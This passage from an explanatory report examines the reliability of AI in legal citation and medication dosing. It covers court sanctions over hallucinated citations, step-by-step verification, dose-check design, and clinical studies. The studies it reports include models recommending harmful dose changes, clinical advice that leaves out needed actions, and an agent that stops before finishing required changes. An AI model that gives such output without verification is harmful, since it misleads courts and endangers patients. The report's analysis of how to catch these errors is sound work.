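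The count probably favours errors that are easy to spot. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but a real case that is misdescribed may go unnoticed unless somebody reads it. The company Vaquill AI found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026 came from the United States, but Charlotin says that US court records are easier to search. Definitions also differ between collections. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

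### How accurate the research tools are

Many legal research products first search a database of real law, then give the model the documents they find. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread a real one.

In the best-known test of such products, published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). With about 200 questions, chance alone could move each figure by five to seven percentage points. Some questions were deliberately difficult, including ones based on a false premise, so the rate in everyday use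 may have been lower. The products have also changed a great deal since the test.

Newer tests measure different things, so they can't show how much those products have improved. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models on Indian law. They did well on established contract principles and older case law but had trouble with recent statutory changes, such as the 2018 amendments to a law on contract remedies. A likely reason is that their training text contained much more about the old rules than the new ones. The models' rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%.

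Hicks describes a recent test by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, in which models wrote legal briefs. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had set aside, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. The cases they cited were real, so checking that the cases existed would not have caught any of these mistakes.

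A law firm needs to know what share of a tool's citations are wrong, and none of these figures gives it. The firm could measure it by having lawyers fully check a random sample. By the rule of three, 300 citations without an error would show that the rate is probably below 1%. Even at 1%, a brief with 30 citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one, if errors are independent. The rate would have to be about 1 in 3,000 for 99% of such briefs to be free of errors.

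### Who is responsible for checking

In US federal courts, Rule 11 makes whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents, and many state courts have a similar rule. By signing, a lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports their arguments.

In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer broke this rule while citing real cases. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' side filed a brief it had revised with an AI tool, and the defendants pointed out false quotations and invented legal principles. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. The judge found no such principle in *Perconti*,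 which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

Will held that lawyers cannot pass their duty to check on to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, and the signer filed the brief without verifying the cases personally. Will ordered the signer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees and already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

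Responsibility gets more complicated when a lawyer from another state leads a case. Such a lawyer usually needs the court's permission to appear, along with a local lawyer who also signs the filings. In 2026 several courts held that the local lawyer has to check them too, but they imposed very different penalties:

- In a Delaware federal case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.
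- In Mississippi, the court acted on its own initiative in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, where both sides had cited invented cases. Two local lawyers who had signed without reading paid $1,000 each. Their out-of-state colleagues paid $2,500 and $3,500 and may not appear in that court for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.
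- In Oregon, a local lawyer had to pay $14,205.66, which was 15% of the other side's costs, even though an out-of-state lawyer had mainly run the case. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the order, which also requires the local lawyer to attach it to any future request to sponsor an outside lawyer.

Penalties vary partly with how lawyers respond to the error. In January, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) identified eight places where two lawyers had misquoted a case, cited one from an unsuitable jurisdiction, or cited one that did not support their point. One lawyer blamed the schedule and fired a law clerk. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that the local lawyer, who promptly admitted the mistake and took a course on AI, only had to send the decision and a personal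 AI policy to a local bar association. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists prompt correction among the factors that usually decide the penalty, along with the number of fabrications and whether the lawyer kept submitting them after a warning.

A lawyer who is evasive about the source of an error can expect less sympathy. In July a federal appeals court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited two non-existent opinions and contained at least five non-existent quotations. The lawyer would say only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions." The court ordered the lawyer to pay the opponent's fees for raising the matter and referred the lawyer to a conduct committee. The judges suspected the lawyer had used AI but said they expected accurate work either way, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations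 draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

Some lawyers have lost the right to take part in a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute over false citations and holdings in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A sanction can also affect a lawyer's admission to another court. In *Glenn Wilder and others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*, a Massachusetts state judge refused to admit an out-of-state lawyer who had been sanctioned in 2025 for motions with invented cases. The lawyer had let the motions be filed under their signature without reviewing them.

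### Checking a filing step by step

A lawyer can check existence, references and quotations quickly, and then spend most of the time on reading.

1. List every citation in the final draft, including those in footnotes. This prevents the checker from skipping any.
2. Look up each reference, and compare the case name, court and year with the draft. This catches invented cases and wrong volumes or pages.
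3. Search each opinion for the words the draft quotes, and note who wrote them. This catches invented or altered quotations and ones taken from a dissent.
4. Read the relevant part of each opinion and mark the passage that supports the point. This catches misdescribed holdings, as in *Perconti*, and cases from a jurisdiction whose decisions do not apply.
5. Run each case through a citator and read any decision that criticises it. This catches cases that are no longer good law.
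6. Repeat the affected steps after any edit. The person who signs should then go through the results. This catches errors that an AI tool adds when it shortens or rewrites a passage that was correct before.

If a quotation doesn't match the opinion, the lawyer should return to the opinion and rewrite the sentence to match it. Just deleting the quotation marks leaves the false claim in place and makes it harder to find.

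Checking only a sample is risky, because one false citation can lead to a sanction. If one of 30 citations in a filing is false and a lawyer checks ten at random, the chance of missing it is two in three. Even the full procedure will not reveal an argument that is accurate but bad for the client, which only a lawyer who knows the case can recognize.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar, argued in 2025 that the time lawyers spend verifying AI output may largely cancel out the time it saves them. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and they can't assume a model's answer is true, so they have to check all of it by hand.

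Suppose a brief with 30 citations takes ten hours to research and write without AI. If a model drafts it almost instantly, the lawyer saves time only if checking takes less than 20 minutes per citation. Checking at five minutes each would save seven and a half hours, while 25 minutes each would add two and a half hours to the job.

Lawyers have to read the cases they cite anyway, so much of the checking is not extra work created by using AI. But when a model supplies a case, the lawyer also has to work out why it is relevant, which a lawyer who found it through research would already know, and may have to find a replacement if the case turns out to be useless.

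Software can also do much of the checking. It can test references and quotations in seconds and show the passage a model relied on next to the claim. This helps most with the exact parts of a citation, which were already the fastest to check. A passage shown alone can mislead a reader who doesn't read the pages around it, and reviewers tend to accept what a system shows them. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a study in which 85% of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

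A third reply is that lawyers use AI for plenty of work that involves no citations, such as summarising a client's documents. Yuvaraj's argument is weaker for such work, although a lawyer still has to check any facts that matter.

Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Widespread use does not settle the question, because some of the time they save may come from not checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often, which suggests that many people start to verify only after a bad experience. Yuvaraj's argument seems most convincing for research-heavy briefs, where reading takes most of the time. AI probably saves more time when the lawyer already knows the cases and mainly needs help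 with the writing.

### What courts and bar associations require

Most of the requirements are older than AI. The American Bar Association's non-binding Opinion 512 applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, supervision and honesty towards the court, to the use of AI. It creates no new rules, as Echo Angel Studio's *When the Brief Cites a Case That Doesn't Exist* explains. Guidelines from a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, also rely on an existing rule, Rule 11, and apply it equally to people who represent themselves.

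Florida has gone further and now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that every legal authority in it exists and is accurately cited. The requirement clearly covers invented cases and wrong references. It is less clear whether it also covers citing a real case for a point the case does not support, but the general duty of honesty prohibits that.

Courts could also check citations automatically when a lawyer files a brief. Since 2024, Free Law Project has offered software that checks whole documents, and a court's filing system could use similar software to return unmatched citations to the sender before a judge reads the brief. It is unclear how many courts do this. Opposing lawyers reported the errors in the Delaware fee dispute and the July appeal, while in Pennsylvania the court found the errors itself.

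An automatic check should prompt the filer for a copy of any case it cannot find, instead of rejecting the filing. If the database lacked 1% of genuine cases, about a quarter of briefs with 30 genuine citations would contain at least one that the check could not find. Such a check would stop most invented cases, but it would have accepted the citation to *Perconti*.

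## Medicine doses

A nurse receives a dose as a single number, such as 120 mg. To get that number, someone has to choose a drug, find the right dosing rule, read several facts from the patient's record and do some arithmetic, and a calculator prevents errors only in the last step.

### From an order to a dose

The table shows the steps for an invented order, for a seven-month-old infant with a fever who weighs 8 kg.

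| Step | In the example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and purpose | A medicine to bring down a fever | Judgement |
| Dosing rule | 15 mg/kg per dose | Lookup in a drug reference |
| Patient's values | Weight 8 kg, age seven months | Reading the record |
| Units | Weight in kilograms, dose in milligrams | Conversion by a fixed factor |
| Arithmetic | 15 × 8 = 120 mg | Calculation |
| Rounding | 120 mg is exactly 5 mL of a syrup with 24 mg per mL | Fixed rule |
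| Limits | At most 20 mg/kg and 1,000 mg per dose | Comparison with fixed numbers |
| Frequency | Every six hours, so four doses a day | Lookup in a drug reference |

A dose lookup has one right answer only once someone has specified the condition being treated, because the same drug can have different doses for different conditions. Rounding has an exact answer, but it can still harm a patient if the rule doesn't suit them. Rounding to the nearest 10 mg changes a dose of about 120 mg by at most about 4%, but it cuts a 24 mg dose by 17%, to 20 mg.

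The record can also be wrong before anyone reads it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found these errors in notes by AI scribes, which turn consultations into written records. If a note has the wrong drug name, a dosing service that reads it correctly will still look up the rule for the wrong drug.

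### Which check catches which error

The infant weighs 17.6 lb. If someone enters 17.6 as kilograms, the rule gives 264 mg, more than twice the correct dose. A decimal point one place too far to the right gives 1,200 mg, ten times the correct dose. The table compares these and two other mistakes against the example's two limits.

| Mistake | Resulting dose | Does the 20 mg/kg limit catch it? | Does the 1,000 mg limit catch it? |
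|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | 264 mg | No | No |
| Decimal slip in the weight (80 kg) | 1,200 mg | No | Yes |
| Decimal slip in the dose | 1,200 mg | Yes | Yes |
| A whole day's amount ordered as one dose | 480 mg | Yes | No |
| Every four hours instead of every six | 120 mg, six times a day | No | No |

The limit per kilogram misses both weight errors because the software divides the dose by the same wrong weight. It divides 264 mg by 17.6 kg and gets 15 mg/kg, which matches the rule. Comparing the weight with the infant's age would catch the mistake, since 17.6 kg is typical of a child of four or five. Comparing it with the infant's last recorded weight would also work. Catching the frequency error requires a limit on the daily total, which the error raises from 480 mg to 720 mg.

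Even if the order is right, a nurse may pick up a stronger syrup. If it contains 50 mg per mL, 5 mL gives the infant 250 mg. No check on the order can catch this, but scanning the bottle's barcode at the bedside can.

### When clinicians disagree about the dose

All these checks assume there is one right dose, but for some drugs, experienced clinicians disagree about what it is. Hospitals often give potassium to patients who have too little in their blood, and even a small dosing error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. In June 2026, *Don't stop the heart* described a test in which a panel of clinicians wrote a set of dosing principles and 20 cases. The 54 clinicians who reviewed them agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management in only 66.8% of the cases they evaluated.

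The researchers gave each case to GPT-5-Chat, a model from August 2025, three times with the dosing principles and three times without. They asked for the target potassium level, the dose, the route, how often to repeat blood tests and what else to do for the patient. With the principles, average accuracy rose from 45% to 65%, and the number of errors fell from 165 to 104. These figures are consistent with 300 graded answers under each condition, but the answers cover only 20 cases. The model made the most errors on doses and accompanying treatments, with or without the principles.

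A target of 1 error in 2,000 makes little sense for this task as a whole, because other clinicians would not agree with a system about a third of the time even if it reproduced the panel's answers perfectly. A hospital could set such a target for a narrower task, such as applying its own potassium protocol once a doctor has decided that it suits the patient. If the protocol gives one answer for every combination of inputs, a conventional program can apply it. If the protocol leaves room for judgement, the hospital should have several clinicians rate how harmful the system's advice could be, instead of counting how often it differs from one reference answer.

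The study's results on abstention are also discouraging. GPT-5-Chat rated its confidence as high in every response, so a confidence cut-off would make it answer either every case or none. A developer could instead have it decline the cases it rated as highly complex, but those made up 80% of cases with the principles and 76% without. That would leave only 12 to 14 of the 60 runs under each condition, far too few to show whether the remaining answers were safe.

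Having the model decline types of cases known to be difficult may work better. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested chatbots on doses for older patients. Doctors often have to reduce these doses when the kidneys work poorly. The chatbots' answers got worse, and potentially more harmful, as kidney function fell and the patients' medicines became more complicated. Repeated runs gave very similar answers, so checking whether runs agreed would have missed many of the errors. A hospital could instead send every patient below a set level of kidney function to a pharmacist, however confident the model is.

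### A review of NHS records

Most tests of medical AI use invented cases or exam questions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) instead used the records of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, looked for problems with each patient's medicines and proposed remedies. An experienced clinician marked the results.

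| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had a problem, and the model flagged one | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Had a problem, and the model identified every issue correctly | 121 of 206 | 59% |
| Had a problem, and the model got every issue and the remedy right | 71 of 206 | 34% |
| Had no problem, and the model flagged none | 59 of 71 | 83% |
| Model fully right, with or without a problem | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

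The perfect score for flagging problems is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's findings before judging each case. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged the same patients only 96.4% of the time. They had chosen patients to cover a wide range of risk, so three-quarters of the sample had a problem. If only one patient in ten had a problem, the same false alarm rate would produce about 15 false alarms for every 10 correct ones.

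The researchers counted 178 failures, and only 25 of them (14%) were factual errors. In three cases, for example, the model was wrong about the contents of Monomil XL, a brand of heart medicine. A lookup in a drug database could prevent that kind of error.

The other 153 failures came from applying medical knowledge badly to the patient or to the way the NHS works. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet provides her dose of 3.75 mg. The model treated the second prescription as a duplicate and recommended stopping it, which would have cut her dose by a third. For another patient, it recommended stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing the dose gradually. A dose calculator would not have caught either mistake.

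If someone had followed the model's advice without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm, and one could have caused severe harm. Normand and colleagues caution that changes to long-term medicines may be less dangerous than emergency decisions.

The model had no drug reference, and the records contained only coded entries, not doctors' written notes. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can consider a patient's wishes or a specialist's reasons if they aren't in the record.

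### Advice that leaves something out

Advice with exactly the right dose can still be dangerous if it omits, say, the blood test that shows whether the drug is safe to continue. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions. The latest version, from July 2026, has 100 cases that resemble real questions from primary care doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, including medicines, tests, referrals and follow-up.

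The main comparison covers 20 general-purpose models, some of them older, and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) puts omissions at 76.6% of all harmful errors, which matches an earlier version of the study. All the models did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed.

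The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated, because the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up. A doctor who treats the advice as complete could still miss any of these actions.

Omissions complicate both setting error targets and letting a service decline to answer. A hospital that checks only the doses a service returns won't count missing warnings as errors. If the service declines to answer, the patient may go untreated. Wu and colleagues estimate that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any system they tested. Declining is therefore safe only if someone else deals with the case promptly.

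Doctors don't reliably fill these gaps either. In a randomised trial, 101 US doctors each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases. They did better with help from GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, but often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Even with its help, they scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

### Where clinical tools get their doses

Doctors increasingly look up doses with tools built for medicine, and one of the most popular is OpenEvidence, an AI search engine. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and answered a question about miscarriage with research that did not apply. The researchers reviewed earlier work on OpenEvidence and ran specific drug queries, according to WHSLA's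 *Article of Interest* (2026). Such a study can show that a serious error is possible, but not how often doctors would encounter one.

The study came out by June 2026, so it does not cover the new models that OpenEvidence released in September. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that one OpenEvidence model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. However, exam questions supply the facts that a dosing service would have to find in a patient's record.

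In October 2026, Doximity, which sells a competing assistant, published a comparison of its new dose verification tool, DoseCheck, with general-purpose models. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company found DoseCheck more accurate and described the other models as full of errors. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes the tool's launch as part of the company's effort to compete on reliability. A company testing its own product can choose questions and scoring rules that suit it, even unintentionally. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison.

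Doximity's assistant has a sensible design, regardless of how reliable the comparison is. In *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions*, Mullie (2026) explains that the system gets doses from a fixed set of validated tools instead of the model's memory. It is supposed to decline to answer when it finds no acceptable evidence, and the company separately measures how often it declines needlessly. This design should prevent most invented doses and arithmetic errors, but not errors from using the wrong weight or looking up the wrong condition.

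Mullie also describes a blinded audit in which doctors gave 50 of the assistant's real conversations an average score of 4.6 out of 5. Some of the answers could still have been dangerous, since 45 scores of 5 and five scores of 1 also average 4.6.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence because they did not test their own product. In their study, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Lazarus reports that Doximity's assistant came first overall, and that OpenEvidence's chief executive objected to Doximity's score because of a "re-test". The exact ranking matters little to a hospital choosing between the tools, because they were so close.

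### Dose limits and ignored alerts

Hospitals had ways to catch wrong doses long before they had language models. Prescribing software compares each dose with stored limits, and many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, do the same. A soft limit triggers a warning that staff can override, while a hard limit blocks the dose. Since a few patients need unusual doses, hospitals usually reserve hard limits for amounts that no patient should receive.

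A soft limit works only if staff act on it. If it flags 70% of seriously wrong doses and staff correct 80% of those, it stops 56% overall. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Most alerts may be false alarms, so a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are careless. Suppose software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern wrong doses. If staff override all 950 false alarms and 10 of the real ones, they override 96% of alerts but still stop 80% of the wrong doses the software flagged. A hospital therefore needs to know how often staff override alerts about doses that are wrong.

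A trial of an AI assistant in primary care suggests that many overrides are mistakes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a red alert about a doctor's notes. They rated 91.8% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The alerts covered care in general, not only doses. The trial found no clear difference in the prescribing outcomes it measured, such as correct use of antibiotics.

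Older digital tools have a better record. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* describes a review of 74 randomised trials from 2002 to 2025, most often of software that advises prescribers. Measures of safe practice were 46% more likely to improve with the tools than without them. These measures record what staff did, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean fewer patients came to harm. The most successful set-ups combined several components and fitted into everyday work.

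Pharmacists can catch errors that no numerical limit covers, such as the right dose of the wrong drug. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* cites research in which thorough review cut medication errors and harmful drug reactions by more than half. It also notes that pharmacists may have to review hundreds or thousands of prescriptions a day, which makes their checks less consistent. A model may help pharmacists most as an additional check. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study in which a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either alone.

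### How often people get doses wrong

People make dosing errors often enough that a system could improve on them without being perfect. In 2001, Rainu Kaushal and colleagues reported 616 errors in 10,778 medication orders for children at two US hospitals, or 5.7 per 100 orders. About 28% of these were wrong doses, or roughly one dosing error in every 60 orders. In a larger study of 19 English hospitals, which Tim Dornan and colleagues published in 2009, pharmacists found 8.9 prescribing errors of all kinds per 100 orders.

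One error in 60 is more than 30 times the rate of 1 in 2,000 that the hospitals in the dosing example would accept, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The doctors in Kaushal's study also had to choose the dosing rule, whereas the service only applies a prescription that someone has already written. The orders date from 1999, before most hospitals had prescribing software. Someone caught many of the errors before they reached a patient.

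Estimates of the resulting harm are much less certain. Normand and colleagues cite figures ranging from 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year from medication errors in the UK.

Few studies give people and models the same dose calculations. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025), three models and 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards answered the same nine questions in mid-2024. In a summary for JournalFeed, Harp reports that ChatGPT-4o and Claude-3.0 were faster and more accurate than the nurses. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. But by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that got all nine questions right could still be wrong on up to 28% of similar ones.

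A hospital can get a more useful baseline from its own work. Pharmacists can take a random sample of doses that staff calculated from the kinds of order the service would handle, and recalculate them. They can then count the errors before and after the usual checks.

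## Choosing and combining the measures

A dosing service can combine a calculator, a second reading of each order and a rule for declining doubtful orders. This is worth doing because tool offloading, checking and abstention remove different errors.

### What each measure removes and leaves

| | Tool offloading | Checking | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it removes | Wrong arithmetic and misremembered formulas | Wrong answers that the checker can recognise | Errors in cases that look doubtful |
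| Errors that remain | Wrong inputs, the wrong tool, bugs in the program | Omissions, and errors the checker shares with the model | Confident errors, and mistakes by whoever takes the declined cases |
| Cost | Building and testing the program, mostly once | Running the checker on every answer and dealing with false alarms | A person's time for every declined case |
| What it can guarantee | The right result for the inputs it gets, if the program is correct | With a proof checker, that a program meets its specification; otherwise only a measured miss rate | A limit on the error rate, if future cases resemble the test cases |
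| How its failure shows | A normal-looking result from a wrong input | Nothing if it misses an error; extra work if it rejects right answers | Nothing if it declines too little; a growing queue if it declines too much |

Omissions are a particular problem for checkers, because a check on proposed changes has nothing to examine when the agent proposes none. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) compared two methods of checking an AI agent's proposed changes before the agent makes them. Both reduced every kind of error, but the most common error was still a required change that the agent never made.

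The better method left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, against 24.9 for the other. It also stopped the agent from finishing too early in 20.7% of failed tasks, compared with 1.8% for the other. A developer who wants to catch omissions should therefore have the checker compare the finished work with the whole request.

### A decision order

Most tasks mix several kinds of work, so the developer should split the task into steps and ask these questions about each one:

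1. Does a fixed rule give the answer from structured inputs? If so, use a program.
2. If not, is it possible to check an answer more surely than the model can produce it? If so, let the model answer and check every answer.
3. If neither is true, have the system decline, or give the step to a person from the start.
4. Would people then have to take more cases than they can handle? If so, do not use the system.

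A program comes first because it prevents errors that a checker would have to catch one by one. Medication safety specialists rank their safeguards similarly. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness* puts automation and designs that block an error at the top. One example is prescribing software that won't let anyone change the route of vincristine, a cancer drug given into a vein. Independent double checks and alerts are in the middle, and training and reminders to be careful are at the bottom.

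Two other rankings place double checks lower. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the US agency for healthcare quality, lists them among the weaker actions. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, from a Canadian association that defends doctors in legal cases, does the same, using the example of one person reviewing another's dose calculation. None of these rankings gives a catch rate, so a hospital still has to measure its own.

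In the four fields, the order leads to these designs:

- **Code:** The model writes the program, tests check it (with a proof if the specification is much simpler than the code), and a person decides what the program should do.
- **Calculation:** A program does the arithmetic, software compares the inputs with their source, and the system asks the user about any missing value or unit.
- **Legal citation:** A database confirms the case, reference and quotation, and a lawyer reads the opinion to see whether it supports the point.
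- **Medicine dosing:** A calculator works out the dose, software compares the weight with the patient's age and last recorded weight, and a pharmacist takes any order that is unclear.

Some companies start with the model and write a program only when the model proves unreliable. *Building an internal agent* describes how the company Imprint had a model check code changes posted in a chat channel and mark the ones engineers had already merged into the main program. The model sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged, and colleagues then ignored those changes. Imprint now lets ordinary code run such workflows and call a model only where needed. An AI coding tool can almost always turn the original prompt into that code in one attempt.

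Starting with the model is reasonable when a mistake only delays a code review. If a hospital did the same with doses, it would find out which steps needed a program by exposing patients to the model's mistakes.

### The dosing service with all three measures

Suppose the model alone gets 2% of doses wrong, or 2,000 of the hospitals' 100,000 orders a year. Wrong formulas and arithmetic cause 1,500 of these errors, and misreading the order causes the other 500. The hospitals add a calculator, then a second model that reads each order separately, then a rule for declining unclear orders. Pharmacists correct the errors that the second model catches, so the service still returns a dose for those orders.

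| System | Wrong doses a year | Orders answered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
| With a correct calculator | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| With a check that catches 80% of the remaining errors | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| With 5% of orders declined, removing 60% of the remaining errors | 40 | 95,000 | 0.042% |

The result is just under the target of 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. No single measure would have been enough, and the margin depends heavily on the check. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and catches only half of the extraction errors, 250 remain after the check and 100 after declining. The service then gets 0.105% of its answers wrong, about twice the target.

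The same thing happens if the check and the declining rule catch the same errors. Suppose a smudged weight both triggers the rule and makes the two models disagree. A developer who tests each measure separately might find that the check catches 400 of the 500 extraction errors and the rule catches 300. If all 300 are among the 400, the rule removes none of the 100 errors the check misses, and the error rate is again 0.105%. So the hospitals have to measure what each step removes after the earlier ones have run.

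A rate of 0.042% is also too close to the target to confirm easily. The service would have only about an 8% chance of answering 6,000 orders without an error, and about a 16% chance of passing the larger test, which permits 10 errors in 33,900 cases. If the check caught 90% of extraction errors instead of 80%, the rate would halve to 0.021%, and the chance of passing the larger test would rise to 89%.

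Preventing extraction errors may take less work than catching them. When Zhong and colleagues removed the fixed form and worked examples from their medical calculator system, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.2%.

### Who handles the declined orders

The service declines 5,000 orders a year, or about 14 a day. If the check also rejects 2% of correct doses, pharmacists have nearly 2,000 false alarms to review. Including the 400 errors they correct, they may have to handle about 7,400 orders a year, or 20 a day.

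Pharmacists make mistakes on these orders too. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that supports a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, pharmacists would get 75 of the 5,000 declined orders wrong, nearly twice as many errors as the service makes on the other 95,000.

Declining would then do more harm than good. If the service had answered those 5,000 orders itself, it would have got 60 wrong, or 1.2%, so handing them over reduces errors only if pharmacists do better than that. To keep the total for all 100,000 orders at 50 errors, pharmacists could make no more than 10 on the declined orders, or 1 in 500.

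The 1.5% covers many kinds of dispensing error, so it may be too high for dose calculations alone. But it may be too low for the orders the service declines, which are the harder ones. Pharmacists' main advantage is that they can get information the model doesn't have, for example by phoning the ward to have the child weighed again. A pharmacist who only looks at the same smudged order may do no better than the model.

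For some declined orders, it will also be unclear whether the drug or dosing rule is right. Those orders should go to a pharmacist or doctor instead of another model. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (2026), an editorial, argues that current evidence may support supervised use of AI in selected work but not independent decisions about medicines.

### Counting each check once

The target of 1 in 2,000 already assumes that nurses stop 80% of seriously wrong doses, so the check in the calculation above has to be separate from theirs. If the hospitals include the nurses there as well, they count the nurses' check twice. Forty wrong doses would then reach patients and four of them would do serious harm, instead of the one case of serious harm a year that the hospitals accept.

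Engineers at chemical plants have rules against this mistake. They often use layers of protection analysis, which *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2016) describes as the dominant method of risk analysis in the US process industry. They count a safeguard as an independent layer only if neither the event that starts the accident nor any other layer can stop it from working, according to the definition in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*.

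The consultancy Primatech adds that if an operator's mistake starts the event, engineers can't count that operator's response as a safeguard. In the dosing service, a nurse who typed the wrong weight into the record should not count as the check on that weight.

Separate checks can still miss the same errors. The second model removes many of the obvious extraction errors, so the 40 wrong doses that reach nurses will probably look more plausible than the errors in the original estimate. If nurses stop 80% of the four serious ones, patients suffer an average of 0.8 serious harms a year, but if nurses stop only half, the average rises to two.

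### A pharmacy that combined all three

Pais and colleagues tested a similar combination at Amazon Pharmacy. Their system, MEDIC, turns a prescriber's directions into clear instructions for the patient. A small language model extracts the parts, such as the dose and frequency, and conventional software assembles them into a sentence. The software stops if, for example, the frequency is missing, there are two different doses, or the route conflicts with a drug database. A technician then has to write the directions without a suggestion.

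A small wording change in a prescription can be dangerous. For example, taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly can kill. Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) reports that standard language models at first made more errors than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used. One of the researchers suggests that training barely penalises a model for changing "weekly" to "daily".

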